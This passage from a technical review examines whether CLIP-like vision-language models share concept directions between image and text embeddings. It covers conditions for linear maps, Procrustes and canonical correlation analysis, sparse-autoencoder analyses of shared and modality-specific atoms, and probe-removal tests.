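Koishigarina and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using an earlier dataset in which some pairs, such as brown cubes, never appear in training. The map scored 1.29% and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. After they reshuffled the data so that every pair appeared in training, the map reached 94.3%. Their example of the original task has five candidate captions. If every item does, guessing would score 20%, and scores near zero would mean that both models systematically preferred the pairs they had seen.

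The map as trained therefore does not generalize to new pairs, and its success on familiar pairs is not evidence of shared structure. The failure does not rule out shared structure, because fine-tuning the whole model also failed. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that holding out pairs also makes the training data less diverse. PUG:SPARE, which has 96 colour-animal pairs, would allow a fairer test.

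A control task could help settle the question. The researcher renames the colours in the captions with a different scheme for each shape, so that a red cube is always called "green" and a red sphere "yellow", then fits a new map. If this map also reaches about 95% on new combinations, the original result reflects the map's flexibility. If it does much worse, the original colour names must correspond to the images in a way that arbitrary names do not.

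Two further results suggest that the map creates at least part of the alignment. In choosing the right attribute for photographs with natural captions, a map trained without shuffled captions scored 0.64, barely above CLIP's 0.63, while a map trained with them scored 0.69. The maps also lowered zero-shot accuracy at recognising single objects on ImageNet from 56% to 46% or 51%, depending on the training data. Both results come from a smaller CLIP model.

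The rise in the probes' cosine similarity to between 0.65 and 0.78 is not independent evidence either, because any map that moves each caption's embedding close to those of its images will also make the new text probe resemble the image probe.

### When a concept-preserving map exists

Gideoni and colleagues set out exact conditions for such maps in October 2026, using standard results from linear algebra. Let $\mu_I^{(k)}$ and $\mu_T^{(k)}$ be the mean image and text embeddings of concept $k$. A linear map $M$ with $M\mu_I^{(k)}=\mu_T^{(k)}$ for every concept exists if and only if, for all choices of numbers $a_k$,

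$$\sum_k a_k\,\mu_I^{(k)}=0\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_k a_k\,\mu_T^{(k)}=0.$$

For example, if the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the text vectors must add up in the same way. The condition is necessary because a linear map preserves sums. It is sufficient because the researcher can choose a linearly independent set of image vectors, of which all the others are weighted sums, and map each one in the set to its text vector. The condition then guarantees that the same map sends the other image vectors to their text vectors.

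For a map from images to texts to exist, every dependency among the images must also hold among the texts, but the texts may have others. For the map to work in reverse too, both modalities must have the same dependencies. If the map may include an offset, as the modality gap suggests it should, these conditions apply only to dependencies whose coefficients sum to zero.

The same analogies can hold in images and in texts even when no linear map takes the image vectors to the text vectors. For example, suppose four concepts have the image vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the text vectors (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both modalities, the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. But the fourth image vector is four times the first, and the fourth text vector is not, so no linear map from images to texts exists. If every pair of concepts has the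 same dot product in images and in texts, a linear map does exist, and it also preserves all lengths and angles. If any dot product differs, no map that preserves lengths and angles can match all the concepts, though another linear map might.

When the image vectors are linearly independent, some linear map fits every concept exactly, even if the names are shuffled. The only weighted sum of the image vectors that equals zero has all its coefficients equal to zero, and the same sum is zero for any text vectors, so the condition for an exact map is always met. In a 768-dimensional space, the image vectors will usually be independent for up to 768 concepts, so only concepts left out of the fitting can test whether the modalities have anything in common.

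Dependencies in real data are approximate, so an approximate version of the theorem is more useful. If a weighted sum of image vectors has length 0.1 and the same weighted sum of text vectors has length 0.8, any exact linear map must stretch that direction eightfold, including any noise along it in new image embeddings. Such a map exists, but it will probably generalise badly.

#### Analogies and similarities in practice

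Gideoni and colleagues tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" on 746 concepts, each with about 5 to 10 photographs. They computed the vector for "queen" minus "king" plus "man" and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. Text models succeeded in more than 75% of cases and vision models in fewer than 45%. They conclude that no linear map between the two kinds of model preserves concepts.

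The conclusion is too strong. Some of their vision transformers have 768 dimensions, so 746 concept vectors can all be independent, in which case an exact map would exist. The missing analogies, which hold among texts but not among images, are also an obstacle only to mapping texts to images, whereas the models they study map images to texts. Some of the difference must also come from the choice of concepts, since we can learn little from a few photographs about what makes Banjul the capital of the Gambia.

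The comparison of similarities has a different weakness. The typical difference between image-image and caption-caption similarities was about three times as large as the difference between two text models. By the same measure, the difference between CLIP's image encoder and another image encoder, DINOv3, was 10.9 times as large. Two image models are very unlikely to have less in common than an image model and a text model. It is more likely that CLIP's narrow cone raises all its similarities, so the measure should be repeated with centred embeddings.

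Their test on omitted concepts is better evidence because it measures generalisation directly. The small retrieval model described earlier recognised omitted concepts only 3.8% of the time. A small captioning model did similarly badly (1.2%, against 84.0% with full training data). The drop was less extreme for LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images (21.5%, against 87.3%). Omitted concepts that leaked into the training data may have inflated LLaVA's score, because stricter filtering roughly halved it. Guessing among the retrieval model's 1,000 prompts would score 0.1%, so 3.8% may reflect a weak common structure, though the confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 9.2%. The average rank of the correct prompt would have shown partial success that top-one accuracy does not measure.

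#### The link to model failures

To see whether misalignment harms finished models, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders of the same architecture. They scored each encoder by how often it and the language model agreed on an item's nearest neighbours. Models whose encoders agreed more with the language model did better on four benchmarks that test for common failures, with tasks such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken or matching captions that use similar words. On two benchmarks of visual and spatial reasoning, the correlation between agreement and performance was close to zero.

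This pattern counts against the simple explanation that some encoders are better at everything. But 26 of the 37 encoders are fine-tuned versions of standard ones, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Gideoni and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that repairing the alignment would reduce the failures. Their measure of agreement doesn't test for a linear map, so the correlation supports a connection with common similarity structure, not with the theorem.

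### Fitting a map with Procrustes or canonical correlation analysis

Ordinary least squares allows any linear map. Two common alternatives restrict the map or change what it optimises.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections. Put the centred image vectors in the columns of a matrix $X$ and the matching text vectors in the columns of $Y$. The method finds the matrix $Q$ that minimises the squared distance between $QX$ and $Y$ while preserving all lengths and angles. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis and another rotation or reflection:

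$$YX^\top=USV^\top,\qquad Q=UV^\top.$$

Dropping the stretches $S$ leaves the best rotation or reflection. This map preserves the similarities among the images, so it can match the images to the texts exactly only if the texts have the same similarities among themselves.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the image coordinates and a weighted sum of the text coordinates that are as strongly correlated as possible, then for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, apply it to CLIP. With $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ as the covariances of the images and texts and $\Sigma_{XY}$ as the covariance between them, the method decomposes

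$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}=Q_xSQ_y^\top.$$

The entries of $S$ are the correlations, and the columns of $\Sigma_X^{-1/2}Q_x$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}Q_y$ are the weights. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance. A low-variance feature then counts as much as a high-variance one, so a feature can have a high correlation but little effect on CLIP's similarity scores.

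Gordon and colleagues show that the method maximises the same quantity as the part of CLIP's loss that draws matching pairs together, but on whitened embeddings. Their concept vectors are useful for editing image embeddings. But they name each vector by comparing it with the mean image embedding of each class, so correct names do not show that the image and text directions match.

All three methods can find a good match between unrelated data, as calculations for evenly spread random vectors in 768 dimensions show:

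| Method | Apparent match on the data used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Least squares | Exact for up to 768 concepts |
| Procrustes | Average cosine near 1 for a few dozen concepts, and about 0.75 for 768 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | At least one perfect correlation for up to 1,536 pairs, and a largest correlation of about 0.53 for 10,000 |

Procrustes overfits because a few dozen random directions in 768 dimensions are all nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can turn any set of perpendicular directions into any other set of the same size. Gröger and colleagues found the effect of such chance matches when they compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with up to eight times as many dimensions as examples. After calibration against shuffled pairs, the Procrustes score's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure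 based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

Restricting the map to a rotation helps it generalise. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* fitted maps between the image embeddings of two separate CLIP-like models, then applied them to the text embeddings. Unrestricted linear and nonlinear maps fitted the images better than a rotation did, but the rotation worked better on the texts. On a dataset of pet breeds, 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit a rotation that worked on the others. These maps connect one model's images to the other's images, or texts to texts, which is easier than connecting images with texts.

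For a test between modalities, the researcher should compute the means, the whitening and the penalty from the fitting concepts alone. Holding out whole families of concepts is also better, because a map fitted on 100 dog breeds can place one more breed correctly by interpolation, even if it has learned nothing that applies to vehicles. The baseline is the same procedure with shuffled concept names, tested on the same held-out concepts.

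### Why training need not make the directions coincide

CLIP's loss depends only on the dot products between images and texts. Multiply every image embedding by an invertible matrix $B$ and every text embedding by the transpose of its inverse, and the dot products do not change:

$$(Bx)\cdot(B^{-\top}y)=x\cdot y.$$

The cosine between concept directions does change. Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1) in both modalities, and $B$ multiplies the first axis by 3 and divides the second by 3. The image direction becomes (3, 0.33) and the text direction becomes (0.33, 3). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.22. If this were the only consideration, the loss would not determine the cosine at all.

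Normalisation limits the argument because every embedding must have length 1 before and after the change. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* proves that if the images are diverse enough, only a rotation or reflection meets this requirement. The same matrix then applies to images and texts, so the cosines between their directions don't change. Therefore, if two models have identical image-text scores, the image and text directions for "dog" must match in both models or in neither.

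Being "diverse enough" in 768 dimensions requires at least 295,296 suitably varied images. Even then, the loss barely constrains the cosine for concepts that lie along axes where embeddings hardly vary. If an image's coordinates on the two axes in the example are both 0.01, the change raises its squared length from 1 to only 1.0007, so rescaling the image to length 1 barely affects its scores.

Even where normalisation fixes the cosine, it does not fix it at 1. It does create some pressure towards 1, because giving every embedding length 1 limits how long the differences can be, and for differences of a given length the dot product is largest when they are parallel. But the loss rewards a larger dot product only for concepts that help to distinguish the right caption from the others in a batch. A batch almost never contains both "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", so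 CLIP can match most images to their captions by objects and colours alone. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that this is why training does not bring the two encoders' directions together, even though both encoders learn which colour belongs to which object.

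## Separating shared from modality-specific components and removing them

Comparing an image direction with a text direction requires labels for a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors called atoms, finds directions without labels. Some atoms are active for both images and texts and others for only one, so the method seems able to separate the shared part of the space from the rest. Two recent studies tried this on overlapping sets of models and reached opposite conclusions about which atoms link images with text.

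### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

Let $u_1,\dots,u_m$ be the atoms, each of length 1, and let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of atom $j$ for embedding $x_i$, which here can come from an image or a text. Training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\lVert x_i-\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_{ij}\,u_j\Big\rVert^2,$$

with at most $s$ non-zero activations per embedding. There are usually several times as many atoms as dimensions, and $s$ is small, for example 20.

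Designs differ in how they choose the active atoms. A TopK autoencoder scores every atom and keeps the $s$ atoms with the highest scores. BatchTopK applies the limit to the average over a batch, so a complicated picture can use more atoms than a simple one. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with the remainder.

The objective has no term for meaning or modality, and very different sets of atoms can reconstruct the same embeddings, even though papers often call the atoms "concepts". Suppose a space has one axis that separates images from texts, a second that encodes "red" and a third that encodes "blue".

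| | Embedding | With split atoms | With shared atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a ruby | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 × "ruby photo" | 0.6 × "image" + 0.8 × "red" |
| Photo of a sapphire | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 × "sapphire photo" | 0.6 × "image" + 0.8 × "blue" |
| The word "red" | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 × "word red" | 0.6 × "text" + 0.8 × "red" |
| The word "blue" | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 × "word blue" | 0.6 × "text" + 0.8 × "blue" |

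The split atoms are the four embeddings themselves. The shared atoms are (1, 0, 0) for "image", (−1, 0, 0) for "text", (0, 1, 0) for "red" and (0, 0, 1) for "blue". Both sets have four atoms and reconstruct all four embeddings exactly. In the split set, no atom is active for both images and texts, even though the step from red to blue is (0, −0.8, 0.8) in both modalities. A lack of shared atoms is therefore weak evidence against shared concepts.

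A tight limit on the autoencoder's activations per embedding favours the split set, because split atoms need only one activation per embedding and shared atoms need two. A tight limit on the number of atoms favours the shared set, because 2,000 colours would need 4,000 split atoms but only 2,002 shared ones.

### Scoring atoms by modality

The modality score of an atom is the share of its activity that comes from images:

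$$\mu_j=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{images}}[z_j^2]}{\mathbb E_{\text{images}}[z_j^2]+\mathbb E_{\text{texts}}[z_j^2]}.$$

An atom is image-only if its score is near 1, text-only if it is near 0, and equally active in both modalities if it is near 0.5. An atom's energy is its average squared activation.

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the average activation without squaring it, which can change the score. For example, an atom with activation 0.4 on 10% of images and 0.2 on 20% of texts scores 0.5 without squaring and 0.67 with it.

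*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* counts every atom with a score between 0.05 and 0.95 as bimodal. This definition is generous, because an atom at the edge of that range has 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. The paper reports that the exact cut-off matters little, since most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Single-modality atoms that link up

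Papadimitriou and colleagues trained BatchTopK autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. In all four, most atoms were active almost exclusively for images or almost exclusively for text. The pattern was stronger among the most active atoms, which account for nearly all of the reconstruction.

However, when the researchers projected all the embeddings onto each of these atoms, many atoms, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, separated images from texts little better than chance, so their directions are nearly perpendicular to the modality gap. The atoms that separated the modalities perfectly tended to be among the most active.

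Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the limit on active atoms explains how an atom can be active mostly for one modality even though its direction barely separates the two. Suppose texts score, on average, one standard deviation higher on an atom than images do. A classifier based on that score would identify the modality with only 69% accuracy. But if the atom is active only for scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above the text average, it is active for 0.62% of texts and 0.023% of images, or 27 times as often for texts. Centring images and texts separately before training would remove this difference in averages and show how many atoms favour one modality because of it.

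To find links between atoms, the researchers introduced the Bridge Score. For atoms $j$ and $k$, it is

$$B_{jk}=\mathbb E\left[z_j^{I}\,z_k^{T}\right]\,(u_j\cdot u_k),$$

where the average runs over matching image-caption pairs, $z_j^I$ is the activation of atom $j$ for the image, and $z_k^T$ is the activation of atom $k$ for the caption. The score is high if the two atoms tend to be active for the same pairs and also point in similar directions. An image atom for red buses and a text atom for red buses would have a high score even if neither is ever active in the other modality. The links found in practice are often many-to-many, between groups of related atoms.

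Summing $B_{jk}$ over all pairs of atoms gives the average dot product between the reconstructed image and reconstructed caption in matching pairs, so each Bridge Score is one pair of atoms' contribution to that average. In the toy example, the ruby photo and the word "red" have a dot product of 0.28. With split atoms, all of it comes from the "ruby photo" and "word red" pair of atoms. With shared atoms, the "red" atom contributes 0.64 and the "image" and "text" pair contributes −0.36.

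Two atoms can have a high Bridge Score without helping the model choose the right caption. Suppose one atom is active for every image, another is active for every text, and their directions are similar. Their score is high, but they add the same amount to the similarity of matched and mismatched pairs. Subtracting the score for shuffled pairs would isolate the part that depends on content.

The atoms are only partly reproducible. The researchers retrained an autoencoder from five random starting points, matched atoms between runs to maximize their total similarity, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The average was 0.16 for all 4,096 atoms and 0.92 for the 512 most active ones, which account for 99% of the activity. This implies an average of about 0.05 for the rest. Changing the mix of images and texts in the training data also changed the rare atoms much more than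 the common ones. An atom that seems to represent a rare concept may therefore appear in only one run, and a researcher should check that it reappears in others before comparing it across modalities.

### A penalty that favours shared atoms

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* turns its assumption that a shared concept has equal energy in images and in texts into a training penalty. The researchers used matching pursuit with 20 active atoms and eight times as many atoms as dimensions, and trained on a million image-caption pairs from LAION. To the reconstruction error they added

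$$-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos\left(z_i^{I},z_i^{T}\right),$$

where $z_i^I$ and $z_i^T$ are the lists of activations for image $i$ and its caption, $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy example this cosine is 0 with split atoms and 0.64 with shared ones, so the penalty favours the shared set.

The penalty requires more than equal energy. An atom that is active for photos of rubies and for the word "blue" could have the same energy in both modalities, but it would never be active for both members of a matching pair. The penalty therefore depends on which captions belong to which images, whereas the assumption concerns only averages.

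The penalty had almost no effect at strengths below about $10^{-4}$. Above about $10^{-3}$, it produced atoms that were active for every input, which raise the cosine but carry no content. The researchers chose the largest strength that reduced explained variance by less than 0.05.

#### The synthetic check

To test whether the penalty creates shared atoms where none exist, the researchers generated data from known atoms, with similarities like those of CLIP embeddings. In one dataset, the image and text versions of each concept had a cosine similarity of 0.999. In the other, their cosine similarity was 0.1 above the average for matching pairs, so the two versions were different atoms.

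| Synthetic data | Autoencoder | Distance from the true atoms | Match with the true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different atoms for images and texts | Plain | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different atoms for images and texts | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Nearly identical atoms | Plain | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Nearly identical atoms | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The penalty made little difference when the true atoms differed. When they were nearly identical, the plain autoencoder learned separate image and text atoms that did not exist in the data, and the penalty corrected much of this. This is a good reason to distrust a plain matching-pursuit autoencoder when it finds few shared atoms. Even with the penalty, recovery was incomplete, with a score below the 1 that would mean a perfect match with the true activations. Neither dataset covers intermediate similarity, such as a cosine of 0.7, where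 a penalty is most likely to merge atoms that should stay separate.

#### Results on six models

The researchers then compared autoencoders with and without the penalty on real embeddings. One of their measures, $\rho$, is the total Bridge Score of pairs that include at least one bimodal atom, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal atoms. The table reports it as a share of the combined total, $\rho/(1+\rho)$. The last column gives the drop in recall@1 from deleting the unimodal atoms, with 256 candidates per query. In each cell, the value without the penalty comes first.

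| Model | Variance explained | Bridge Score involving bimodal atoms | Recall@1 lost without unimodal atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 25% → 81% | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 → 0.787 | 61% → 80% | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754 → 0.742 | 80% → 94% | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755 → 0.747 | 90% → 94% | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 58% → 69% | 0.023 → 0.006 |
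| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 42% → 60% | 0.007 → −0.006 |

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* concludes that bimodal atoms carry the entire alignment between images and text. That conclusion is too strong for SigLIP 2, where pairs of unimodal atoms still account for 40% of the Bridge Score after the penalty. The paper also reports that $\rho$ rises more than tenfold across models, but this is true only of CLIP ViT-B/32, and in the others $\rho$ rises by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

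The smallest CLIP model also loses far more recall than the others when its unimodal atoms are deleted. The OpenCLIP model with the same architecture loses only 0.018, so size alone can't explain this. The training data or some other detail of OpenAI's model may be responsible.

### Whether the penalty builds in its answer

An obvious objection is that the researchers trained the autoencoder with a penalty that favors using the same atoms in both modalities, and then found that it did use them. The objection is strongest for $\rho$, because an atom's Bridge Score with itself is the average product of its activations for an image and its caption, which is close to what the penalty increases.

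The researchers reply that the penalty does not always create shared atoms, as the synthetic check shows, and that the small value of $\beta$ keeps reconstruction almost unchanged. They also combined how well unimodal atoms detect modality and how badly bimodal ones do into a single score. It rose in all six models, from 0.847 to 0.915 in CLIP ViT-B/32 but only from 0.897 to 0.899 in SigLIP. They argue that the penalty can't have raised the score directly, because it affects an atom only on the few embeddings that activate it and does not act on unimodal atoms at all.

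These replies show that the result is not pure invention. If the embeddings had no common structure, an autoencoder could not describe them with shared atoms and still reconstruct them about as well. But the replies show only that a good description with shared atoms exists, not that it is the right one. The penalty also did not make the solution more reproducible. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the average distance between dictionaries from different random starts rose from 0.15 to 0.22, although the researchers had justified the assumption partly as a way to reach more stable solutions.

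The choice of autoencoder matters about as much as the penalty. On the same CLIP model, deleting the unimodal atoms lowered recall by 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders without the penalty, compared with 0.12 for matching pursuit with it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because TopK and BatchTopK explained less of the variance (0.78 against 0.84). With 64 times as many atoms as dimensions and 50 atoms active at a time, pairs with a bimodal atom accounted for 73% of the Bridge Score in both BatchTopK without the penalty and matching pursuit with it.

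Training on shuffled image-caption pairs with the same penalty would test the objection more directly. If bimodal atoms accounted for much less of the Bridge Score on correctly matched pairs, the original result would have to depend on the correspondence between images and captions. If they accounted for just as much, the penalty alone could produce the result.

In CLIP ViT-B/32, the share of the Bridge Score that involves bimodal atoms rises from 25% to 81% while explained variance changes by 0.02, so reconstruction quality cannot settle the disagreement between the two studies. In the toy example, both sets of atoms correctly describe the same four points, and both preserve the match between the two red-to-blue steps. A claim about sharing should rest on properties of the embeddings that hold under either description, or on the effects of changing the embeddings.

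### Deleting atoms

Deleting atoms tests their functional role. The next table compares the original embeddings with reconstructions from all the atoms and from bimodal atoms alone. The autoencoders are those trained with the penalty, and their training data included neither COCO nor ImageNet.

| Model | COCO recall@1: original | All atoms | Bimodal atoms | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy: original | All atoms | Bimodal atoms |
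|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Deleting the unimodal atoms removes most of the modality gap. In CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, the distance between the image and text means falls from 0.81 to 0.15. The paper's claim that the deletion does not harm performance holds for zero-shot classification, which hardly changes, and for retrieval on LAION in every model tested except CLIP ViT-B/32. On COCO, however, recall falls by 3 to 10 points. Centring the reconstructions leaves more of the gap on COCO but preserves recall better.

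Replacing the original embeddings with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowers zero-shot accuracy by 22 to 30 points, a larger loss than deleting atoms causes afterward. The part of the embedding that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct must therefore contain much of what distinguishes one class from another. These experiments cannot show whether that part is shared or modality-specific because, as the researchers acknowledge, their analysis covers only the reconstructions.

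Unchanged recall also doesn't show that the deleted atoms lacked content. Suppose the bimodal atoms give the right caption a score 0.03 higher than its closest rival's. If the unimodal atoms shift that difference by at most 0.01, deleting them can't change the ranking, even if they always add to the right caption's lead. That lead is usually wider with 256 candidates than with many thousands, so deleting atoms is less likely to change recall in this test than in a search through a large collection.

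The most strongly activating examples suggest that some unimodal atoms may not be modality-specific biases, as the paper describes them. The description fits the group with the highest energy. The text-only atoms in that group have an average cosine above 0.95 with each other, so they are small variations on a single direction, like the "text" atom in the toy example. Other unimodal atoms seem to represent ordinary subjects, such as sports and electronic devices for image-only atoms, and news and traditional holidays for text-only atoms. Photographs and captions can both be about sports, so these atoms may be halves of shared concepts, as Papadimitriou and colleagues would expect. Checking whether the image atom for sports has a high Bridge Score with some text atom would help test this.

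### Adding text vectors to image embeddings

If a text direction has the same role as the matching image direction, adding it to an image embedding should produce the embedding of a changed image. In the toy example, adding "blue" minus "red" to the ruby photo's embedding gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is exactly the sapphire photo's embedding.

Adding "blue" alone works less well. The result, (0, 0.8, 0.8), lies halfway between the image and text regions and has the same cosine, 0.57, with the ruby and the sapphire. Dropping the "text" atom first gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.8), which is closer to the photos, with a cosine of 0.78, but still equally close to both stones. Removing the modality component puts the query in the right region, but selecting the right stone also requires subtracting "red".

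*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* tests this kind of arithmetic on FashionIQ, a set of clothing photographs. Each example has a source photo, a target photo and a text describing how they differ. The researchers added the text's embedding to the source photo's and used the sum to search for the target. They scored each method by averaging recall at 10 and recall at 50.

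| Query | Range over six models |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.50–0.63 |
| Source photo alone | 0.57–0.69 |
| Source photo plus text | 0.68–0.82 |
| Source photo plus the text's bimodal atoms | 0.68–0.82 |

Random guessing among 256 candidates would score 0.12. Adding the text raised the score by 10 to 15 points over the photo alone in every model, so the text embedding carries information usable in image space without a fitted map. This supports a functional role for some shared directions. It is weaker evidence that the text acts as an edit, because the text alone finds many targets, and two partial descriptions of a garment should work better together than either does alone. A stricter test would reverse the change, for instance from "is not red but blue" to "is not blue but red". Moayeri and colleagues observed that CLIP often ignores negation, so both texts might add much the same mixture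 of red and blue.

Restricting the text queries to their bimodal atoms improved retrieval by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, but it made the queries look more like image embeddings. A classifier based on the distance to a query's tenth-nearest target image distinguished ordinary queries from real images with 86% to 99% accuracy. For the restricted queries, its accuracy was 61% to 77%, where 50% is chance. Centring the text vector or taking the difference between two prompts would also remove most of the text-specific offset, so either would be a good baseline for judging what the autoencoder adds.

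### Projecting a text-derived attribute out of images

Text directions can also be used to reduce bias with little computation. For example, a search for "a nurse" might rank photographs of women above equally relevant photographs of men. A developer can subtract the embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of a woman", rescale the result to length 1 to get a vector $t$, and project $t$ out of every image embedding, as in the test of functional role.

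No labelled photographs are needed, but the method depends on how well $t$ matches the direction that separates the groups among images. Let $v_I$ be the average embedding of photographs of women minus that of photographs of men, with the photographs otherwise alike. For a prompt with embedding $c$, the difference between the groups' average scores is $v_I\cdot c$ before the projection and

$$v_I\cdot c-(v_I\cdot t)(t\cdot c)$$

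after it. The second term removes only the part of the difference that passes through $t$.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.49 between image and text atoms for everyday objects. If $v_I$ and $t$ have the same cosine, the projection leaves 87% of the length of $v_I$. With equal noise in every direction, a probe that identified gender from the images with 99% accuracy could still reach 98% after retraining. If the "nurse" prompt also has equal components along $t$ and along the rest of $v_I$, the projection removes only 36% of the difference between the groups.

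Projecting out $v_I$ gives the two groups the same average embedding, and so the same average score for every prompt, at least until the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. Because $v_I$ is a difference of means, estimating it requires well-matched labelled photographs. The better direction to remove depends on whether the aim is to neutralise one wording or to equalise the groups.

### Refitting the probe after removal

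Successfully removing one direction can leave the concept in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested the common practice of deleting a probe's direction from a model's internal features and using the drop in performance to measure how much the model depends on the concept. The experiments used small language and sequence models on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, where the correct internal state is known.

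After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered features. Its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. It stayed at 100% in one transformer and went from 98.7% to 98.8% in one Mamba model. Accuracy also recovered after Jiang deleted all the directions used by a multi-class probe.

When we delete the direction a probe reads, neither a large nor a small drop in the model's performance shows whether the model depends on the concept. Suppose a model stores a label $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can read the label perfectly. If the model also reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on the label. On the bracket task, for example, deleting one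 direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, but the retrained probe was as accurate as before.

Jiang recommends iterative nullspace projection, a method from earlier work, which repeats the removal until no linear probe does better than chance:

1. Train a probe and project out its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until held-out accuracy reaches chance.
3. Remove all the collected directions from the running model and measure its performance.
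4. Compare the result with the removal of equally many random directions.

Deleting subspaces with this method removed 71% and 89% of two pretrained models' accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. In one case, deleting the whole subspace destroyed almost all of the model's performance, although deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which suggested that the model did not use the concept. Deleting that direction was an uninformative test because the features varied no more along it than along a random one.

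A probe trained on standardised CLIP embeddings can easily put large weights on coordinates that hardly vary, in which case deleting its direction removes almost nothing. A better control than arbitrary directions is therefore random directions along which the embeddings have a similar variance. A concept's subspace can also contain its correlates, such as grass for "dog". A useful check is to delete the subspace of a related concept and test whether performance on captions about dogs falls less than it does when the "dog" subspace is deleted.

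At the final embedding of a CLIP-like model, a refitted probe can still read a concept that no longer affects image-text matching. A concept affects matching only along directions in which texts vary. In the earlier example with one weak common axis, images lie at $c(1,5,0)$ and texts at $c(1,0,5)$. Projecting the text direction out of the images leaves them at $c(0.96,\,5,\,-0.19)$. A new probe still separates the images perfectly by concept, but their dot product with every text is now zero.

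In a real model, trying other texts serves the same purpose as refitting. After removing the direction for "a photo of a dog", a researcher can check whether "a terrier on a sofa" still ranks dog photos above cat photos. If it does, the removal disabled one description of dogs, and the model can still match the concept through another. At earlier layers, the rest of the network processes the features further, so the full procedure with repeated probes is necessary.

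The same reasoning applies to the atom deletions. High recall from the bimodal atoms alone shows that they are sufficient for matching, but the unimodal atoms could still hold a second copy of the same information, as in the $(y,y)$ example. Ranking captions with only the unimodal atoms would test this. Recall at chance would support the claim that these atoms carry nothing shared, and recall well above chance would be evidence for the linked pairs that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe.

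## What zero-shot classification and retrieval scores show

Zero-shot classification tests whether probes transfer from text to images, because the prompts act as linear probes. Developers report zero-shot accuracy for almost every CLIP-like model, so it is the most common evidence on whether images and text share concepts. The evidence is indirect, because the score also depends on the wording of the prompts and the other classes in the list.

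### Zero-shot accuracy and trained probes

A linear probe trained on the same encoder's features of labelled images is a baseline for zero-shot accuracy. In the original CLIP paper, prompts did about as well on average as a probe trained on four labelled images per class. Across datasets, a probe needed a median of 5.4 images per class to match the prompts, with a range from less than one, for flowers and satellite pictures, to 184. With full training sets, the probes beat the prompts by 10 to 25 percentage points on most datasets. The prompts came within 3 points on only five datasets, and on all five both methods exceeded 90% accuracy.

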